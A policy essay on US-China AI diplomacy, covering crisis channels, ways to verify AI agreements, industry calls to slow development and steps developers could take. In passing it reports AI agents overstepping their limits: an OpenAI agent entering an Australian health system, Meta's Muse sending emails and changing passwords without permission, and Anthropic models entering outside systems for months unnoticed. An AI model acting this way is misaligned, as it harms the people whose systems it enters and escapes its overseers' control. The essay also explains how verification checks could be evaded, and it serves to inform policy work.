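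The Chinese record gives even less support to the idea that communication leads to limits. Washington and Beijing have set up a series of crisis mechanisms since 1998 without agreeing on any ceiling for their weapons. Starting with confidence-building and leaving limits until later, as Brookings recommends, is still sensible because the early steps are useful even if nothing follows them. But this record gives supporters and opponents of the incident channel little reason to expect it to grow into a treaty.

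The gap between American and Chinese models is small, which makes the situation more like 1969 than 1946. That gives some hope for limits, and is a reason to doubt that a much larger American lead would make China more willing to accept them. But SALT depended on both sides believing that building more missiles wouldn't bring victory, and many people in AI still expect a decisive advantage from being first. An article in War on the Rocks points out that a leading country that expects such an advantage has little reason to join a system that warns its rival of major advances.

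Some people think Washington and Beijing will take crisis communication seriously only after a scare like the Cuban missile crisis. Freeman and McFarland consider waiting for one too risky for both sides. The American and Soviet governments acted only after the 1962 crisis, but they had already put their ideas on paper, and they signed the hotline agreement within eight months. Chinese and American officials could agree on a message format and a list of contacts now, before a crisis, even if their leaders aren't yet ready to rely on them.

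## Whether an agreement could be verified

An interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Chinese officials could give the same answer about American companies. Verification would let each side check whether the other was keeping its commitments. The difficulty of verification depends mostly on what those commitments are.

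### What each side would check

A government that receives an incident report can check it fairly easily against records from its own networks, but it has nothing to check if no report is sent. According to China Central Television, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health data system in June 2026, and the company did not notice until August and told Australia on 10 September. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from a security think tank in Geneva, proposes a reporting window of about 72 hours. If that window had started when OpenAI noticed the intrusion, the company would have missed the deadline by at least a week. If it had started at the time of the intrusion, the deadline would have passed before OpenAI knew. Each side would therefore want to know how well the other's developers look for incidents.

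To check a pre-release test, a government needs to know that the developer ran it properly and that the model it tested is the one it released. The developer can check the second by comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' weights. The fingerprints will differ if even one number has changed. This comparison doesn't show whether the test was any good. Many national rules depend on developers reporting on their own models, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says such reporting doesn't replace outside oversight.

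A training limit caps the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. To check it, each country would have to account for the work of every large group of AI chips in the other. A halt on dangerous AI development would be even harder to verify, because each side would want assurance that nobody was secretly continuing the work, even in small experiments.

The most recent joint work on these problems is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. Its twelve authors come from China, the United States and Europe, and include Jeffrey Ding. The paper examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "Nobody used these 50,000 chips for training in March" is such a claim, whereas "AI must stay under human control" is too broad. The paper discusses verification based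 on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and treats the three as complementary. It also finds that some of the available methods are more mature than others, and that arrangements both countries could accept will need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that:

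- a declared model came from the data and computing work its developer described;
- the model has the properties the rules require;
- known data centres did no other large jobs;
- there are no secret data centres.

A cheater will exploit whichever of the four tasks the inspectors do worst, so excellent checks on three of them provide little protection if the fourth is weak.

### How much an inspector may learn

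Arms control agreements are rare, although arming is expensive for both sides. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to the need for monitoring, which has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state. An inspector who visits a base to count missiles also learns how to attack the base. If no form of monitoring can meet both requirements, no agreement is possible, even if both sides sincerely want one.

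Inspections of AI systems can reveal too much or too little. A developer could prove a great deal about a model by handing over its weights, but the inspectors' government could then copy it. Physical access to the computers reveals too little, because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a person standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. The missile limits of 1972 avoided this trade-off because each side could count the other's silos by satellite without learning how the missiles worked.

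Cryptographers have found ways to narrow the trade-off. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its own secret data and prove to the other that it did so and got the stated result, without showing the data. The program might test a model on 500 questions about pathogens and reveal only whether it passed. Some recent Nvidia chips can already do limited work of this kind when the data are not very sensitive. The Oxford group thinks that doing it for the most sensitive models would take serious investment in data-centre security. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, who also favours such methods, proposes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, so that outsiders need not take the developer's word.

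Even perfect cryptography would leave some trade-off between transparency and security. A complete list of a country's AI data centres would help inspectors, but a rival could also use it to choose targets. A country that expects its rival to attack before falling too far behind won't want to disclose those locations.

### Counting chips

Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes it practical to track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. A register would record each chip's serial number, owner and location.

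Software can help confirm a chip's location. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ways to check where chips are, who uses them and what for, and think these could be working in about a year. They wrote with American export controls in mind, but say the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

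An owner can defeat a location check by tampering with the chip, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent this. Chips sold before any register existed are a larger problem. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary businesses, but a secret project would need only a small fraction of them.

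### Looking for data centres from outside

Satellites are the most readily available method, since governments can use them without asking permission. The best clue is cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

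Analysts will probably struggle to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one in satellite images. Infrared images may show that a building stays at a steady temperature day and night, which suggests that its computers run constantly, but they don't show what the computers are doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent source among several, since investigators can't rely on company publications alone.

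Electricity records can also help identify data centres, because most commercial buildings use less power at night and data centres don't. But cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern, and American officials have identified 137 of them in the United States. Power companies hold the records, so a foreign inspector would need the host government's help.

Verification is harder if a state deliberately hides its chips, which it could do underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They also note that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

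### A training run that shrinks

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a site that large running for that long.

Better methods reduce the compute a developer needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows what it would take to match the original model later, using the same chips.

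| Years later | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 289 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 3,333 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 1,111 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days | 370 |

After two years, a cheater could match the old model in about a month, or in 289 days using only about 1,100 chips, too few for analysts to find reliably in satellite images. A treaty with a fixed ceiling would therefore weaken every year, even if everyone obeyed it.

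The calculation leaves out several things that would slow a cheater down. It counts only the final run, but developers also use compute on experiments and failed attempts. It assumes that the chips never break down and the cheater has the data, the staff and the latest methods. But faster chips would help the cheater, as would AI that helps with research. The threefold figure is also an average, and the transformer design behind today's language models was alone worth about two years of normal progress.

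### Watching a declared data centre

Once a government has declared a data centre, inspectors can count its chips and watch them with tamper-proof cameras. Other industries already have permanent inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). International nuclear inspectors can also take environmental samples, a method listed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but a forbidden training run leaves no residue, so AI inspectors need records of the computing itself.

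Inspectors can repeat part of a training run if the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code it used. They pick a few stretches at random, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A dishonest developer might try to design data or code that passes the rerun while hiding its real purpose, and Baker and colleagues consider detecting this an open problem.

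The records also have to be complete. A developer might give an honest account of one training run and leave out another. To catch that, inspectors could measure the power the chips use, estimate how much work they did, and compare it with the work the declared jobs would require. Baker and colleagues warn that small jobs could fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

Other methods use security features in the chip itself, which can make it start only with approved software and keep a protected log of what it does. This could give inspectors more exact information than any other method, but both countries would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. Network taps attach to the cables between chips and record the data that pass through them. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, whatever chips the centres use, but someone still has to build the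 taps.

*If you can't trust, then verify* describes the Glass Perimeter, a proposal for recording everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. It assumes that the two countries will never trust the same processor. They would use optical splitters, which divide the light in a cable and send a copy of the signal down another one, so that each side could examine the copy with equipment it trusts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the same problem.

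Most of this technology is at the pilot stage. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Baker and colleagues expect that, until engineers make substantial progress, a determined state could get round both the chip features and the attached devices.

### How many chips to check

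Inspectors can look for hidden work at a declared site by checking a random sample of chips rather than every chip. If 2% of the chips are running hidden work, the chance that a random sample of 150 includes none of them is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. Checking 150 chips therefore finds at least one violation with about 95% probability. The sample needed is almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000, so random checks remain practical at very large sites.

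This assumes that a check always recognises hidden work. If it does so only half the time, the probability of detection falls to about 78%. Smaller amounts of hidden work are also harder to find. When it runs on 0.2% of the chips, 150 checks find it only 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 1,500 checks to get back to 95%. Checks can also flag honest chips by mistake. If one in a hundred does, 150 checks at an innocent site will produce one or two false accusations on average.

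Timing is a less obvious weakness, because a cheater could run the hidden work on every chip for just 2% of the day, or about 29 minutes. If inspectors checked all 150 chips at the same random moment, they would have only a 2% chance of catching it. They would have to spread the checks over different times or rely on logs that the operator can't alter. However well inspectors chose the chips, the checks would not cover a site the government had not declared.

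### Witnesses and spies

A secret AI project needs staff, who could report it. Whistleblower programmes to encourage this could start without any new technology. Scher suggests modelling them on an American programme that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported financial wrongdoing, giving them 10 to 30% of the penalties collected. An AI programme might also promise asylum to a whistleblower's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical facilities. Scher lists lie detectors as another option but admits that scientists have not shown them to be reliable.

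These methods depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who exposed a military project would take an enormous risk, and so would an American who revealed a classified one. The true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years, despite its many employees.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, track chip purchases and recruit informants without the other government's consent. Each side would certainly use these methods, though it may be unable to show its evidence to a third country without exposing a source. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, a small enough group for an agency to watch. But AI already does a growing share of the research, and a project that runs mostly on AI agents will have few people to watch or recruit. Human sources are among the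 most readily available checks today, but they may become less useful as secret projects become more dangerous.

### A halt led by the two countries

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would prevent anyone from retraining some existing models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

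Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At the speed used earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the upper limit but only 18 days to reach the lower one. So the rule would prevent a small group from quickly training a large model in private, but the group could still easily do a smaller run that was supposed to be monitored. If methods kept improving threefold a year, after two years those 16 chips could match the ability of a model trained at the upper limit of 10²⁴ in about 200 days.

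The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, which is the hardest part to verify. About half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, according to a study Scher cites. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Inspectors might more easily detect larger tests, which matter because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in bigger ones. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut effort on such research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

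Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also admit that a country could leave openly and use its remaining chips to race ahead, and that there is no political will for such an agreement yet. They propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

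Monitoring all the chips would remove a lot of uncertainty, and the draft accounts for better AI methods more fully than a simple ceiling would. But the draft depends on nearly every verification method working, including the search for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight such proposals and found that those proposals gave less attention to hidden chips than to monitoring declared ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips.

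### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she argues that a pact need not wait for trust or shared values. Under her proposal, the two countries would agree on early warning signs and on which catastrophes they want to avoid, such as AI that copies itself without permission or enables biological attacks. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause.

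This requires much less than MIRI's halt, because developers could continue until a warning sign appeared, but it isn't necessarily easier to verify. Anyone monitoring the chips can see a sudden increase in computing, but a company can conceal another of Wagman's signs, which is how much AI research AI does by itself. And once developers had to stop, each side would face all the problems of checking a halt.

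Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying makes sense. In the invented race game, at a disaster risk of 0.1, a country expects 90 points if it races alone and 55 if both countries hold back. If its rival catches it early and starts racing too, it expects 49.5. With no other punishment, complying is the better choice only when the chance of getting caught is above about 86%. At a 50% chance, the two countries would need an additional penalty of about 30 points for getting caught. A rival that discovered the violation late might already have lost, so a faster check could be more useful than a more thorough one.

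Wagman is right that countries don't have to trust each other before making an agreement, as the missile limits of 1972 showed. But those missiles could be counted by satellite, whereas much of what Wagman wants to measure is inside companies' computers.

### What inspectors might miss

Distillation takes little compute, so a developer could use it to get around a limit on training. Inspectors would have to examine the training data to detect this, because the number of operations could be within the limit. MIRI's draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations for additional training of an existing model.

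A promise not to publish a model's weights would be among the simplest to verify, because everyone can see when a company publishes them. Once people have downloaded the weights, verification becomes almost impossible, because no inspector can find every copy or learn what each person does with it.

Chips made in China weaken verification plans that rely on American or Taiwanese suppliers. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a Chinese plan for a national network of data centres that would use at least 80% domestic chips and cost about $295 billion over five years. Chinese officials had announced that total in January 2025, according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). Monitoring features in Nvidia's chips would not cover such a network. China would have to admit inspectors to its factories, and it would probably ask for the same access to American suppliers.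 Network taps and power meters look more promising because they can work with any manufacturer's chips.

Each government must also be able to check how the other enforces the rules at home. If Beijing reported that its police had inspected every data centre in Guizhou, Washington would want to visit a few itself.

### What could be checked now

Some modest agreements can already be verified. If a developer publishes a model's weights, either government can download the model and run the agreed tests, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. That would show whether the developer had told the truth about its own tests. Both governments could also confirm within days that a company had kept a promise not to publish a model's weights. They could mostly check a cap on the size of new data centres by satellite, provided that it applied to all large data centres, not only those used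 for AI.

The incident channel is partly verifiable. Officials can confirm that a message is genuine and compare it with what they see on their own networks, but they can't be sure the other side reports every incident. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television in early October that he understood the channel was already running, though neither government appears to have announced this.

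Tests of closed models are harder to verify. Outside evaluators working inside a company could confirm the results, and a fingerprint of the weights could show that the company released the model they tested. But neither country's developers are likely to admit evaluators from the other's government, so the two sides would need a neutral group or cryptographic methods, which so far work only on a limited scale.

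A ceiling on frontier training runs cannot yet be reliably verified. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment first. That seems plausible for runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in declared data centres. It is much less plausible for a halt that also covers small experiments, and no one has shown how to verify such a halt.

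Promises about military AI would be at least as difficult to verify. A targeting system may need little compute, and neither army will let the other examine its software. An agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions would therefore depend on each side's interest in honoring it.

The two governments could still start work on verification technology before they agree on any limit. The Institute for Progress recommended in August 2026 that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. A trial like the American and Soviet Joint Verification Experiment could be small. Engineers from both countries could attach their own recorders to one rack of chips, train a harmless public model on it, and take turns trying to hide a second computing job from each other.

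## What developers can do without their governments

American and Chinese developers can publish safety methods and put their models through the same tests without asking either government. Agreeing to slow down is much riskier, because competition law in both countries may forbid it. Whether one company may privately warn another about an accident depends on what the warning contains and who receives it.

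### What they already share

Researchers in both countries read each other's published papers, and publishing a paper sometimes leads a developer to disclose safety information. Before Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, peer reviewers persuaded the company to add details about the model's safety. DeepSeek would probably not have given the same details to an American competitor that asked for them.

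Developers also share software. The Economist reported in May 2026 that Baidu and others had adopted Anthropic's code for communication between AI agents. Because the code is open source, Baidu can use it without a contract with Anthropic. A flaw in it could affect agents in both countries, so engineers in both have a practical reason to warn each other.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper this is already a common release standard, but each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise a company that ignores its own.

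Private meetings have been less balanced. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The organisers had left out the large Chinese technology companies, so the talks could not produce a promise from a Chinese developer.

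The companies now also do business with each other. A column in DoNews, *中国大模型出海，该高兴更该警惕* (2026), says that OpenAI began offering Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to business customers of Codex, its coding tool, on 30 September. A week later, Amazon's cloud service added GLM-5.3 and agreed to share the revenue with Z.ai. The columnist warns that this business depends on temporary political tolerance in Washington and could end with a single ban.

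### Legal limits

American export rules generally don't apply to published information, so it is legally easier for American developers to publish safety research than to share it privately with a Chinese company. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, to its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send it even fairly ordinary unpublished technology. OpenAI could post a safety technique on its website, but emailing Z.ai the unpublished details might break the law. Sharing safety research with Chinese companies that aren't on the list probably needs no licence in most cases, unless the research includes controlled information about chips or weapons.

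In 2019 American export restrictions led the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a private network where companies and governments share information about hacking, to suspend Huawei. The Commerce Department later allowed companies to share some technology with firms on its trade blacklist when developing public standards. A standards body may therefore be a legally safer place for technical discussions than a private meeting.

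Competition law is a problem for joint limits because customers lose the benefit of competition when rivals agree to delay their products, even for safety reasons. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without government participation. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the European Union abolished such individual exemptions in 2004. Its only comparable guidance on standards agreements covers sustainability. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, though it allows some exemptions. An American waiver would therefore not protect a US-China agreement everywhere.

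Chinese security law makes exchanging failure reports harder. Under rules from 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid people from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. If Moonshot found a flaw in an American company's software, it could tell that company but could not pass the details to OpenAI. An American developer that told Moonshot about a flaw in Kimi's software should expect the Chinese government to know within days.

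Developers also have trade secrets to protect and politicians to worry about. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that AI companies should put American national security first. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said Anthropic was the only frontier developer to bar companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners were based in China. Anthropic introduced this ban in September 2025, having already banned use from inside China.

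The ban covers customers, so it doesn't stop Anthropic's researchers from publishing research or meeting Chinese colleagues. But a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary can't buy access to Claude to compare Claude's safety with that of the company's own model. Chhabra also told the senators that the Communist Party wanted "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies. After that testimony, Anthropic would find it awkward to announce a partnership with Moonshot.

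### The calls for a slowdown

The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The Next Web reported an early count of 1,134 signatories, which had grown to nearly 1,400 by mid-September. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, according to Fortune.

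Many of the signatories agreed on little beyond the need to prepare. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought it was better to have a plan than to panic. Meta's chief scientist also signed. On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' talk was full of "doom".

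In its official response, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI. It hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, together with other labs and open-source developers. That wording neither excludes nor invites Chinese companies. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down.

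OpenAI went further in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that it was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Within hours of Amodei publishing his essay on 12 September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Constantin reports that Anthropic is letting its evaluators work from its offices and publish their findings. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific. The Chinese outlet TMTPost, in *全球AI大厂呼吁前沿模型“限速”* (2026), listed Google DeepMind among the companies calling for a "speed limit" on frontier models.

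None of the September pledges depended on a Chinese developer doing the same. Outside evaluators, for example, can start work at OpenAI whatever Moonshot does. China mattered more to how far and how long the companies would slow down. According to Huxiu's *阿尔特曼、马斯克，同时给AI踩刹车* (2026), Amodei wanted a larger American lead to make room for a slowdown, whereas Altman put more weight on safety rules shared by the United States and China.

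Outsiders can't easily tell how much the American companies have slowed, since they don't know how fast the companies would otherwise have gone. On 15 September The Paper, in *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* (2026), noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had announced no limit on capabilities, no pause in training and no plan to delay their next models. According to TMTPost, however, OpenAI had already stopped some internal work on GPT-6 Astra and delayed the model's release because of its cyber abilities. By early December both Altman and Amodei said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had been a real competitive disadvantage.

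### How Chinese companies answered

The clearest reply came from Huawei, which makes AI chips as well as models. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that Chinese AI was not yet powerful enough for its developers to see the risks Americans described. He wanted Chinese developers to speed up. Kuai Keji, in *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), reports that he expected Chinese companies to reach the same judgement as the Americans once their technology had caught up.

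Xu's argument is already out of date for cyberattacks. Moonshot removed cyber-related training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro a month after he spoke, so at least one Chinese developer had seen a risk and acted on it. Huawei also has a commercial reason to want a faster race, because developers buy more chips when they are racing. Still, Xu's prediction may prove right. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer similarly says that China's position may change as its companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

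On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Z.ai announced new financing of about $5 billion. According to Yicai, in *港股大模型双雄大跌* (2026), about 60% would go to its next model, computing infrastructure and a "fully self-training" system. The current model would build the next one's training environment, produce its training data and improve the infrastructure. Amodei wanted to slow down this kind of self-improvement. Z.ai must have planned the financing before it read his essay, so it wasn't a direct response. But its founder, Tang Jie, did acknowledge the safety problem of whether the model could judge for itself when to stop training and when to correct its mistakes.

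Z.ai would struggle to afford a slowdown. It spent 2.2 times its revenue on research in the first half of 2026, and after July it spent about HK$220 million a day of newly raised money. Its investors are paying for better models. Anthropic could survive a delay more easily because it had just reported its first adjusted operating profit.

The security company 360 responded differently from Huawei. It told TMTPost that a speed limit only gains time and that developers can't be trusted to examine themselves, so independent specialists should test their models by attacking them. 360 sells this service and so has an interest in recommending it, but its proposal resembles the American pledge on outside evaluators. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba do not appear to have answered the September call publicly. The Paper's long article on the debate quoted an academic, an investor and a consultant, but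 no Chinese model developer.

Senior Chinese scientists rejected the slowdown again at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who directs a large laboratory in Shenzhen, as saying that "development is paramount". Gao would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, thought that evidence and markets should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. But he also called for mandatory incident reporting and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with new technology. American developers would therefore find more interest in China by proposing to share failure reports than by proposing to slow down.

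### Four practical steps

| Step | Who could start it | Main cost | Government permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety methods | Any developer, alone | Competitors get the work free | Usually none |
| Exchange failure reports | A few companies and a neutral organisation | Embarrassment, lawsuits and exposed weaknesses | Usually none for general lessons, possibly needed for technical details |
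| Use the same outside tests | One developer in each country and an evaluator | Staff time, delays and access for outsiders | Usually none for open models, possibly needed for closed ones |
| Agree release standards | A standards body, or companies with legal advice | Lost sales while a model waits | Probably needed for an agreement to delay releases |

Publishing is the easiest step, and developers could make it more useful by including what failed. A Chinese team deciding how to filter biology questions would benefit from knowing which filters Anthropic tried and abandoned. But a criminal could also learn how the filters fail, so developers would have to keep some details private.

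Sharing failure reports would probably prevent the most trouble for the least money. In 2026 Meta's agent Muse sent emails and changed passwords without permission, according to Huxiu. Anthropic's models entered outside systems without authorisation, and TMTPost reports that the company's own checks missed this for seven months. Another developer could have checked its own logs for the same behaviour if it had known what to look for.

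Developers could share reports of AI safety incidents through a system modeled on one in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. An AI version could be based in a third country such as Singapore. It would accept a short description of what an agent did, which safeguard failed and how someone noticed, but no code or unpublished software flaws. Excluding those would avoid most of the problems with export rules and Chinese security law. Companies would still hesitate to report anything that might end up in a lawsuit, and a Chinese developer might tell its regulator first, or tell only its regulator.

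Common tests could begin with open-weight models, since an evaluator can download them without the developer's help. Huxiu reports that the American evaluation group METR has run pilot assessments at four companies. If Moonshot and OpenAI both asked a neutral evaluator to run the same test of whether an agent stays inside its test environment, customers could compare the results. Giving an American group the kind of access to Moonshot that employees have is much less realistic. A Singaporean or Chinese evaluator using the same published procedure would be easier to accept, though outsiders would have to judge how independent it was.

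Release standards are the hardest of the four. Companies could lawfully adopt the same published standard if each decided independently, but competition law is meant to prevent them from agreeing to hold back their models together. The international standards committee for AI already has American and Chinese members, so it could write a common procedure for testing before release. The process would be slow, and members might agree on how to test but not on what score should stop a release.

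American companies that sell Chinese models could move faster. Amazon could tell Z.ai that it will offer the next GLM only after the model passes a published test for biological misuse. This would not require a treaty, and Z.ai would lose revenue if it refused. Amazon would have to apply the same test to its own model, Ergo, or the condition would look like a way to exclude a competitor. Z.ai could still publish the weights, so Amazon would have influence over the company but no control over where else the model is distributed.

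### Whether companies should lead

One argument for company leadership is that companies can act faster than governments. Washington and Beijing took six months to arrange their first AI session after agreeing to hold one, whereas OpenAI matched Anthropic's evaluator pledge in hours. Developers also know their systems best. John Schulman, chief scientist of the American developer Thinking Machines, would prefer that labs voluntarily design ways to pace development before the government steps in. Because Trump opposes new restrictions, a government plan could take years.

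Early contact is also useful even if it doesn't lead to agreement. An American developer might race ahead and then discover that it can't safely make its next model. It would then need Chinese companies to stop too, after spending years trying to defeat them. Engineers who already knew their Chinese counterparts could at least explain the evidence to them quickly.

Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argues that the executives calling for a slowdown wanted to protect their market dominance, noting that their companies were still buying computing power and preparing new models. Some Western critics also fear that safety rules will leave the market to a few large companies. Huxiu similarly argues that outside evaluation adds costs that only the largest developers may be able to pay. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot privately wrote a release standard, smaller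 companies and the public would have no say in it.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment warns that a voluntary arrangement could leave almost as much risk as before if a single major company did not go along with it. He thinks governments would eventually have to turn an industry consensus into law. Beijing could also overrule whatever Chinese developers promised. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told the Hong Kong forum that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

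These objections are persuasive against letting companies decide the pace of AI by private agreement. They are much weaker against a shared test or a published account of an accident, which others can examine and which bind nobody outside the companies. Developers could answer part of the complaint about secrecy by publishing who attended each meeting and what they agreed on. They could also invite Chinese companies next time, since the scholars who came to Geneva in 2023 had no models to test.
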